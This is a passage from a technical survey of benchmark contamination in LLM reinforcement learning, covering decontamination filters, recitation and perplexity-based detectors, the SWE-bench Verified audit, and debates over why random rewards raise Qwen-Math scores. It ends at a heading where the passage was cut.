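The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper also show that overlap can raise accuracy without the model recalling answers. The researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model had not seen. Accuracy did not improve on a related benchmark, although the model scored close to chance there both before and after training. The model seems to have learned how MuSR problems work. If a pretraining corpus contains many problems that closely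 resemble those in a reinforcement learning set, the reward could start high or rise quickly for the same reason, even if the model has memorized none of the answers.

### What developers filter out

Alibaba's filters add a second condition to the usual 13-gram match. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the condition for removing a training text s_t because of a test text s_e:

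|LCS(s_t, s_e)| ≥ 13 and |LCS(s_t, s_e)| ≥ 0.6 × min(|s_t|, |s_e|)

The shared series must contain at least 13 tokens and cover at least 60% of the shorter text. This keeps training texts that share only a common expression with a test problem. But the condition applies only to texts that already have a 13-gram match, so it cannot catch anything the first search missed, such as the reworded question about multiples of 11.

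For Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's researchers used the same 60% ratio but first removed irrelevant punctuation and symbols, which helps the filter match problems written in different notation. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* shows that the filter can catch problems that differ only in their numbers. It removed a MATH training problem about the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, because the test set has the same problem with 9 instead of 8. The researchers checked the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data against every test they reported. For the pretraining data, they say only that they checked against "datasets such as" GSM8K and MATH, so it is unclear whether they also searched it for AIME problems.

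Qwen2's developers also tested whether the remaining overlap affected scores by removing every test item that shared any 13-gram with the training data. Performance on the rest was consistent with performance on the full test. This is reassuring about exact copies but is weaker evidence about reworded ones, because a test item with a reworded copy in the training data would still count as clean.

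The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) describes a filter aimed mainly at midtraining, a late stage of pretraining, because earlier research suggests that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. The filter samples n-grams from each document and looks for them in the benchmarks. Its first version missed the whole SQuAD benchmark because of an error in preparing the text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that the Olmo filter removed 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of those for MBPP in its tests.

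All these filters protect test problems, not the problems that researchers later use for reinforcement learning.

### Where reinforcement learning problems come from

Huang and colleagues identified public material, of the kind web crawls collect, as the source of most problems used in reinforcement learning. Azerbayev and colleagues found lists of problems, discussions and hints in the OpenWebMath pages they inspected. Xu and colleagues give AIME 2024 as an example of a benchmark whose problems originally came from the web.

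Training problems may also have entered Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data indirectly. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Alibaba's researchers generated part of that data with an earlier model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct. They had first trained that model further, which included fine-tuning on problems drawn partly from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and from NuminaMath, another collection of math problems. If the generated text contained reworded versions of those problems, researchers who later use the originals for reinforcement learning would be training Qwen2.5-Math on problems similar to ones in its pretraining data. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the corpus.

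Other researchers besides Huang and colleagues and Xin have compared reinforcement learning data with test sets. Of the samples removed for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 5,878 came from reinforcement learning data. In the most extreme case, *Soft Contamination* found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

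An overlap check that leaves out pretraining data can make problems seem newer to a model than they are. *SRPO* found no shared 8-grams between its training set and 1,200 competition problems from DeepScaleR, a dataset also used for reinforcement learning, and describes these problems as unseen. The check did not cover the starting model's pretraining data, which may well contain them.

None of these audits compares a reinforcement learning set with a pretraining corpus, which is the comparison needed to test the causal claim. MATH allows a rough estimate because researchers use its training problems for reinforcement learning, and its training and test problems both come from high-school competitions. If the training problems are as common on the web as the test problems, about 7% of them would have a 30-gram match in OpenWebMath.

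Recall on that scale would barely affect the reward curve. In the earlier worked example, learning the answer format raised the mean reward from 0.38 to 0.67. If the model could recall the answers to 7% of the problems instead of 60%, the mean reward would rise only from 0.22 to 0.25. Even this small rise assumes that the model remembers every problem with a match, and Llemma's results suggest that it doesn't.

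The share could be much larger for Qwen2.5-Math, whose mathematical corpus has more than 1 trillion tokens, compared with 15 billion in OpenWebMath. Wu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and found that it could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word. They had no access to the corpus either, and inferred the contamination from what the model reproduced.

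## Can models recite problems they were meant to solve?

Some models can recite benchmark problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes more than half of them exactly, while Meta's Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, completes under 4%. Text that a model reproduces exactly was very probably in its training data. It is harder to establish whether the model also memorized the answer, which is what matters for the reward.

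### Completing the question

Wu and colleagues cut each question off at 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and had the model continue it, using greedy decoding and no chat template. Their partial-prompt completion rate is the share of questions for which the continuation exactly matches the missing text. Given the opening of the 2^24 question, Qwen2.5-7B restored the original, while Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question about the divisors of n, with five multiple-choice options.

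The table shows the percentage of questions that models completed when given the first 60% of each question. The AMC set comes from the American Mathematics Competitions, and Minerva Math dates from 2022.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 43.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 48.2 | 0.0 |
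| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen2.5 models could not complete a single question from AIME 2025 or this version of LiveMathBench, both of which appeared after Alibaba released the models. If Qwen were just better than Llama at predicting how a mathematics question continues, that skill would carry over to new questions.

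Exact matching could also fail on the new tests for reasons unrelated to memorization, such as longer questions. Wu and colleagues' second score, ROUGE-L, helps check this because it measures partial overlap, using the longest common subsequence, on a scale from 0 to 100. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78 and Llama3.1-8B scored 41. On LiveMathBench they scored 33 and 32, so Qwen's guesses about new questions were hardly closer to the real text than Llama's.

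The results depend on how much of each question the prompt includes. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 and Llama3.1-8B completed 3, although neither model could have seen them. AIME questions often end with a stock request such as "Find m + n", which a model can predict without having seen the problem. Shorter prompts reduce this effect. Given the first 40% of each MATH-500 question, Llama completed 0.6% of them, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2%.

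Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* and got similar results. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, showed no memorization.

Yan and colleagues also treat Minerva Math as contaminated, because a Qwen model's scores on it rose sharply after training on rewards unrelated to correctness. The completion rates give little support to this, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish only one of the 272 questions, even though the test had been public for years. The model may have seen the answers in other wording, but the jump in scores does not establish that.

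### Answering without the whole question

Wu and colleagues also measure partial-prompt answer accuracy, the share of shortened questions for which the model's continuation contains the correct answer. The next table gives this accuracy, in percent, by how much of the question the model was shown, again with greedy decoding and no template.

| Model and test | Whole question | First 80% | First 60% | First 40% |
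|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 63.8 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 7.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems right no matter how much of each question the prompt includes. If it were working the answers out, removing more than half of the text should lower its score, as it does on AIME 2025.

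The row is perfectly flat partly by chance, since each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. When Wu and colleagues drew 16 random samples per problem instead, accuracy was 18.3% with the whole question and 13.8%, 14.6% and 14.2% with the shortened versions, so the last part of the question does help a little. On AIME 2025, the same procedure gave 6.9% with the whole question and 1.7%, 0.8% and 0.0% with the shortened versions.

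Llama3.1-8B is a poor control for this measure. It answers only 1.6% of complete MATH-500 questions in this setup, so we can't tell from its 2.4% on shortened questions whether it has memorized any of them. It also answered one AIME 2025 problem correctly from 40% of the text, though it solved none with the full text. Wu and colleagues attribute this to faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right number.

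The instruction-tuned Llama is more useful, because it can solve many of the complete problems. Given only the first 60% of each problem, it still answers 15.0% correctly. Some of these answers are probably lucky guesses, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers. Sometimes the opening contains all the necessary information, and Llama may also have memorized a few problems.

A stronger model should be better at guessing and inference, so 15% is too low a baseline for Qwen. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct keeps about a third of its full-question accuracy when 40% of the text is missing. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept the same share, it would answer about 25% of the shortened questions correctly. It actually answers 53.6% correctly, more than twice as many, which is hard to explain without exposure to the test.

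These results come mostly from greedy decoding, whereas RLVR samples responses at random. With 16 samples per problem at temperature 0.7, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 45.5% when it saw only the first 60% of each question, and from 72.2% to 68.5% when it saw the complete question. At this temperature, random sampling weakens recall but does not eliminate it.

### A recited question can still get a wrong answer

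A model may be able to recite a question without being able to answer it. Given the first 60% of each of the 30 AIME 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 questions but answered only 4 correctly, so it got at least 2 of those 6 wrong. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 10 and answered 3 correctly, so it got at least 7 of those 10 wrong.

A correct answer doesn't necessarily show that the model had stored the answer, because a model that restores the missing text can then solve the problem by reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 273 MATH-500 questions from the first 60% of their text. At its usual success rate of 72.2%, it would solve about 197 of these, so recalling questions and then solving them could account for most of the 268 correct answers it gave in total. The other 71 could come from guesses, inexact recitations or stored answers.

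Two AIME 2024 responses in Wu and colleagues' appendix illustrate the difference. The first problem asks for the largest possible real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z, where z is a complex number with |z| = 4. Qwen2.5-7B saw only the text up to "(75 + 117i)" and supplied the rest from memory. Its steps then lead to the right answer. They reduce the problem to maximizing 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, whose maximum is √(324² + 432²) = 540.

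The second problem asks how many triples of nonnegative integers add up to 300 and satisfy another, more complicated equation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the question and proposed a Python program to search for the triples. It then wrote "output" and the correct number, 601. Nothing had run the program, and the response doesn't check the 45,451 triples that add up to 300 or derive 601 in any other way, so the model had most likely memorized the answer.

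A model earns no reward just for memorizing a question. The completion rate identifies problems that were probably in the training text, but it overstates how many of them the model can answer from memory.

Wu and colleagues tested benchmarks rather than reinforcement learning problems, but the same procedure would work on a training set. A researcher could truncate each problem before the run, record which ones the model completes, and then check whether those problems reach full reward first.

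### Post-training hides recitation

The Qwen3 models show how easily this test can miss memorization. Alibaba released each one as a base model and as a post-trained version, which had further training to follow instructions and reason. The table compares the two versions' results on MATH-500, in percent, with no template.

| Model | Questions completed from 60% | Correct answers from 60% | Correct answers from whole question |
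|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8 | 31.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 21.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0 | 42.6 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 21.4 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 49.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4 | 24.8 | 74.0 |

Larger base models recite more, but the post-trained models all complete under 8% of problems. On the AMC problems, the completion rate falls from 48.2% for Qwen3-14B-Base to zero for Qwen3-14B. The two models are equally accurate on complete MATH-500 questions, but Qwen3-14B answers half as many shortened questions correctly. Its accuracy on shortened questions is a third of its accuracy on complete ones, the same ratio as for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Testing only Qwen3-14B would therefore give little reason to suspect contamination.

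Post-training probably leaves the memorized problems in the model's weights. A chat template, which cannot change the weights, lowers Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy on the shortened questions from 49.6% to 25.2%, much as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is likely because the template leads the model to answer the fragment as a message instead of continuing it as text, and post-training teaches models to do the same. Tests for recitation should therefore use the base model, which outsiders cannot do when a company offers only the post-trained one.

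The template barely changes Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy on complete questions, which falls from 74.0% to 73.4%. A model that can recite a test may therefore still be solving most of it by reasoning, although a complete question could be a strong enough cue to trigger recall even inside a template.

### Detecting memory from probabilities

Another way to look for contamination is to measure how predictable a text is to the model. Pretraining raises the probability of the text in the corpus, so a problem the model has seen should surprise it less than a new one. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of T tokens, where P(y_t) is the probability the model gives to token t after reading everything before it:

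perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(y_t))

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If the probability is 0.9, the perplexity falls to 1.11. A related detector, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens in the text, on the theory that a memorized text contains few tokens with low probability.

*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) applied this idea to 31 models, using up to 3,000 problems each from the training and test sets of GSM8K and MATH. It measured perplexity only on the solutions, because some models were not trained to predict the questions. It also measured how accurately each model predicted runs of 5 and 10 tokens, which is closer to a recitation test. Wu and colleagues cite the study as an early sign that benchmarks had leaked into the training data of several models, including early versions of Qwen.

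Researchers need a comparison to interpret perplexity, because a simple, conventional solution has low perplexity even if the model has never seen it. The result also depends on which tokens they score. Yan and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 during training with incorrect rewards and found that the perplexity of the answers fell while the perplexity of the full text rose. A detector that scored the full text would have found less evidence of memorization even as the answers became easier to retrieve.

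### Detectors after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes these detectors much less reliable, as Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning increase the probability of particular texts, whereas RLVR reinforces responses that the model writes itself, so a reference solution doesn't become more probable simply by being in the dataset.

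One study tested contamination detectors by adding half of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems to a reinforcement learning dataset, then trying to tell the added problems from the rest. It also used two sets of generated logic puzzles. Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random problem from the training set above a random problem from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, detection by perplexity had an average AUC of 0.51, and detection by Min-K% had an average of 0.49.

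Tao and colleagues' own method, Self-Critique, averaged 0.70 on this model and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The model solves a problem, then is given its solution and asked to solve the problem another way. The method compares the model's uncertainty at each token of the two responses. If the pattern hardly changes, the model is probably still following a line of reasoning that earned reward in training. These scores are modest, and the AIME results rest on about 15 problems on each side, so chance could easily shift them by 0.1.

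Pretraining contamination interferes with Self-Critique. Tao and colleagues put half of the GSM8K test set into the reinforcement learning data of a small Qwen model, which had probably seen much of GSM8K in pretraining. Self-Critique worked much better on the problems with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure, but not on a random subset of the same size. A model may stick to one solution because it saw the problem in pretraining, because reinforcement learning rewarded that solution, or both. However, Tao and colleagues estimated pretraining exposure from perplexity, so their sorting of the problems was uncertain.

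Reinforcement learning can also make earlier contamination harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model. They then trained it with GRPO on clean problems and applied ten detectors before and after GRPO. The AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.61 for a detector based on the model's average loss (log-perplexity), and from 0.89 to 0.80 for the best detector, which compares the model with a reference model. After 156 steps of GRPO on a larger dataset, several detectors performed close to chance.

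The contaminated model kept much of its advantage after GRPO, averaging 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model whose fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data were both clean. The gap had been 8.8 points before GRPO, so GRPO reduced the benefit of contamination as well as the evidence of it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the concealment to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can shift a token's probability. Their analysis suggests that clipping lets the model's confidence on unseen problems rise toward its confidence on those it has seen. When they removed clipping, the loss detector's AUC fell only to 0.73. They introduced the contamination through fine-tuning, so their experiment does not show that GRPO also hides contamination from pretraining. It probably could, since clipping works the same way regardless of where the model's confidence came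 from.

The detectors look no better on models that other researchers have released. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak et al., 2026) tests whether detectors can tell 30 problems in each model's reinforcement learning data apart from the 30 problems of AIME 2026. The paper's own method, also called LaRA, removes key information from a question and measures how the model's internal activations change. The table gives the AUC for four detectors.

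| Detector | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | LIMR | Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

No detector works on all three models. Min-K% scores 0.26 on LIMR, well below chance, because it usually ranks the new problems as more familiar than the training problems. Self-Critique does well on one model and falls below chance on the others.

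Even the good scores are hard to interpret. The training problems are older Olympiad-level questions, many of which have probably been on the web for years, while all the comparison problems come from a single 2026 competition. A detector could separate the two groups by style, or by whether the model saw them in pretraining, without picking up any effect of reinforcement learning. Verbatim completion by the base model is better evidence of pretraining exposure than any of these scores, because a model is very unlikely to produce the missing 40% of a distinctive question by chance.

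### Remembered bug fixes

Code benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real bug from a public repository and automated tests check the result. OpenAI created it in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, for reasons it gave in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Over the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

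OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also concluded that frontier models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. The models it tested could reproduce original material from certain tasks, including the fix a human programmer had written.

The two faults can make each other worse. A test that accepts only one way of fixing a bug favours a model that remembers the original fix over one that works out a different, equally good solution. If developers used tasks with such narrow tests for reinforcement learning, models would be rewarded for recalling the original fix but often not for sound reasoning. In mathematics, both earn the reward.

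OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too and estimated, in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

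## Why can random rewards raise test scores, and is contamination the reason?

Random rewards can raise a test score because reinforcement learning sometimes brings out abilities a model already has, even when the reward doesn't depend on whether a response is correct. Recalling memorized answers is one such ability, and it probably accounts for part of the best-known result, a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because random rewards have also raised scores on logic tasks that the models show no sign of having memorized.

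The training reward in these experiments cannot saturate in the usual way. If a coin flip decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, the average reward stays near 0.5 throughout training, and only the test score changes. The experiments are indirectly relevant to premature saturation because they show how much of the early rise in an ordinary run could happen without the model learning anything from its rewards.

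### Rewards that ignore the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the competition problems in DeepScaleR, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows how many percentage points it gained with each reward.

| Reward | Which responses earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
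|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Every reward brought a large improvement within the first 50 steps, although the random reward took longer to reach its final level. Giving the random reward with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 eventually led to similar accuracy. At 0.001, with 16 responses to each of 128 problems, only about two problems per batch would have any rewarded responses. At a probability of 0, training had no effect, as expected, because every response gets the same reward.

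The effect depended heavily on the model. When Shao and colleagues repeated the runs on eight more models, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards, but Llama and OLMo2 models usually stayed the same or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. They concluded that researchers should not test a new reward on Qwen models alone.

A gain of 21.4 points also looks less impressive because it only brings the model's score to 70.8%, slightly below the 72.2% that Wu and colleagues measured for the untrained model when they gave it just the question. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model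 with a few worked examples in its prompt.

Training with correct rewards raised the model's score to 78.5%, well above its score on bare questions. Random rewards therefore seem to have recovered ability that the prompt was suppressing, while correct rewards both recovered that ability and improved on it. It remains unclear how random rewards recover this ability, and whether it is reasoning or memory.

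### A habit of writing code

To find out why random rewards raise scores, Shao and colleagues examined how Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes its solutions. Before training, 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python code, although the model could not run it. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. During training with random rewards, the share with code gradually rose to 95.6%, and accuracy rose too. With rewards for correct answers, the share rose at first, then fell as the model became more accurate when reasoning in ordinary language.

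To check whether the code caused the higher accuracy, the researchers made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only a model that does it well.

Shao and colleagues also trained the model with rewards that it could earn only by avoiding Python. The format reward then stopped helping, which fits their explanation. But the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500, so something other than code must also improve. They suggest that the model's responses may become less repetitive.

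A model that prefers to write code may still be recalling text from its training data. In one of the AIME 2024 responses described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave a correct answer as the output of a program that it never ran. Shao and colleagues give a similar example, in which the model has to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It writes a short program, gives the output as 10.816653826391969, and converts this to the exact answer, 3√13. The decimal is right to 14 places. A model is unlikely to calculate so many digits without running code, so it had probably seen this square root in its training text, though not necessarily this problem.

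Other evidence suggests that the model learned a method rather than memorised answers. Shao and colleagues report that it stays accurate when they change the numbers in well-known benchmark problems, which it could not do by reciting the original answers. They suspect that its pretraining data included many mathematical solutions written with code. If so, the random reward brought out a way of solving problems that the model had learned in pretraining.

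### How clipping gives noise a direction

Both the code explanation and the contamination explanation are incomplete without a reason why random rewards would push a model in a particular direction. The proposed reason is GRPO's clipping rule.

GRPO computes the ratio r between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the response. Each token then contributes this term to the objective that training tries to increase:

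min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the response's advantage, and the clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Under random rewards, a response is equally likely to get a positive or negative advantage, whatever it contains. While the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, upward and downward pushes on a token cancel out on average. Above 1.2, clipping blocks further increases but still permits decreases, so the average push is downward. Below 0.8, clipping blocks further decreases, so the average push is upward.

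Wu and colleagues show why clipping favours tokens that are already likely. If a token has an old probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes the token down. Its lower limit is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which it can cross, so clipping sometimes pushes it up. The same asymmetry favours every token with an old probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can cross either of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the pushes roughly balance.

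Clipping has an effect only when training makes several updates from the same batch of responses, because the ratio is exactly 1 until the weights change. To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in some runs, and in others they changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced a single update. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code use and accuracy within 650 steps. With other random seeds, however, runs without clipping sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

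The June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* leaves the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the later conference version presents clipping bias as the explanation.

Even if this is right, it's still unclear what clipping amplifies. Shao and colleagues say it strengthens the habit of writing code, while Wu and colleagues say it strengthens memorized answers, which have high probability because of contamination. Clipping would strengthen both, since it depends only on a token's probability.

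The contamination version is also incomplete. It requires the model to learn an unlikely answer format before it can retrieve the answers. Clipping favours likely tokens, so it does not explain how random rewards would teach that format.

### New arithmetic problems

Wu and colleagues reasoned that if Qwen improves under random rewards because it is good at mathematics, it should also improve on problems it has never seen. They wrote a program to generate such problems and named the dataset RandomCalculation. Each problem is an arithmetic expression built from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and fractions, squares and cubes of them. The expressions take between 1 and 20 steps to evaluate, with 1,000 problems for each number of steps.

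They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 for training and 300 for validation. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the level the starting model reached when only the best of its 16 attempts at each problem counted. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most a small gain on the 5-step problems and even less on the 10-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, made performance collapse.

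Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. This does not follow from the two experiments, because they differ in several ways besides whether the model had seen the problems.

The correct reward is one of them. Many answers in RandomCalculation are long decimals, which the model almost never gets exactly right, so a reward of 1 or 0 gave it too little to learn from. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a continuous score, where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

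reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + δ), 1)

One of the 5-step problems is 45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81², which equals about 8586.000365. A model that leaves out the middle term and adds 45² and 81² gets 8586 and earns 0.9998. An answer of 8,000 still earns about 0.47. On MATH-500, by contrast, an answer is either right or wrong. Random rewards don't depend on the answer, so the new formula cannot explain why they failed, but it makes gains on the two tests hard to compare.

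The tasks also require different skills. A MATH-500 problem is usually a question in words, so the model has to choose a method before it calculates, while a RandomCalculation problem states every operation and requires only accurate execution. The model also trained on other competition problems for MATH-500, but for RandomCalculation it trained on the same kind of expression it was tested on.

Random rewards can only bring out ability that the starting model has but fails to show. On MATH-500, the template lowers the starting model's score by more than 20 points. If it lowers the score much less on long arithmetic, random rewards would have little to recover there, whether or not the MATH-500 gains came from memory. The token probabilities are ambiguous in the same way. Wu and colleagues report a typical value of about 0.5 on 10-step problems and much higher on MATH-500 answers. They attribute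 the difference to contamination, but a model also assigns higher probabilities to its answers on problems that are easy for it.

To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers would need to compare problems that were in the model's pretraining data with problems of the same kind and difficulty that were not, using the same reward and answer format for both.

### Comparing responses before and after training

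For a second piece of evidence, Wu and colleagues used ROUGE-L, here on a scale from 0 to 1, to compare the model's responses before and after reinforcement learning.

| Reward | MATH-500 | RandomCalculation, 5 steps | RandomCalculation, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Incorrect | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

Responses to MATH-500 changed much less than responses to the arithmetic problems, and they changed least under random rewards. The model's token probabilities also shifted less on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was retrieving the same memorized solutions before and after training.

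The difference between the tests is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two responses from the same untrained model would be. Solutions to word problems share many ordinary phrases, while a long calculation can diverge completely after one different number. Comparing rewards on MATH-500 avoids this problem, but the difference is small.

The overlap scores are also consistent with the code explanation, although Wu and colleagues suggest otherwise. In Shao and colleagues' run, the share of responses with code rose by about 31 percentage points, so most responses could have kept their style. An average overlap of 0.6 is easily compatible with a change of that size.

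### Two years of the same competition

The AIME results in Shao and colleagues' paper are a closer comparison than RandomCalculation. The 2024 and 2025 competitions have the same type of problem and answer format, and both scores come from the same training runs. Only the 2024 problems could have been in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data.

On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. We would expect this pattern if contamination explained the gains. Gupta and Joshi also note that the random-reward gains largely vanished on the newer test.

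Recall could easily explain the whole gain on AIME 2024. The test has 30 problems, so a gain of 10.2 points is about three more correct answers, and Wu and colleagues found that the model could answer four of the problems when given only the first 40% of their text. But nobody has established that the three additional correct answers were to problems among those four. The 2025 competition may also have been harder for the model for reasons unrelated to memory, and with so few problems, chance could account for some of the difference between the two years.

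### Is the clipping bias large enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and contamination explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, using Shao and colleagues' settings except for the prompt, and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

They then bounded the influence of clipping. For a single response under these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping at the upper limit. They conclude that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal.

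The bound is weaker evidence than it appears, because it compares the sizes of the two terms and ignores their direction. Under random rewards, the larger term is noise that averages to zero. A small bias that always points the same way would grow in proportion to the number of responses, while the noise would grow only with the square root of that number. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise in one response could therefore match it after about 300 responses, and each training step uses 2,048. The clipping bias may not be that consistent, but the bound alone doesn't rule out that it is.

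Their experiments are a more serious challenge because, across repeated runs, accuracy on MATH-500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues report. Differences in the prompts may matter, but it is unclear what they were. Chen and colleagues say that their prompt told the model to put its answer in a box and that Shao and colleagues' prompt did not. However, the June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* says that its Qwen2.5-Math prompt included this instruction.

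In both sets of experiments, training without clipping sometimes raised the score, so clipping is not necessary for every gain. A meaningless prompt also helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so perhaps almost any disturbance can weaken the harmful effect of its default prompt.

Chen and colleagues find that the model's entropy fell during random-reward training with clipping and rose without it. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible responses, so lower entropy means greater confidence. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so greater confidence cannot explain all the gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress under random rewards when trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model whose most likely responses are wrong can become more confident in its mistakes.

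Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations. However, they used a different training set than the original study, a learning rate one fifth as high, half the batch size and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, so their failure to find a gain doesn't refute the original result.

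### Gains outside Qwen-Math

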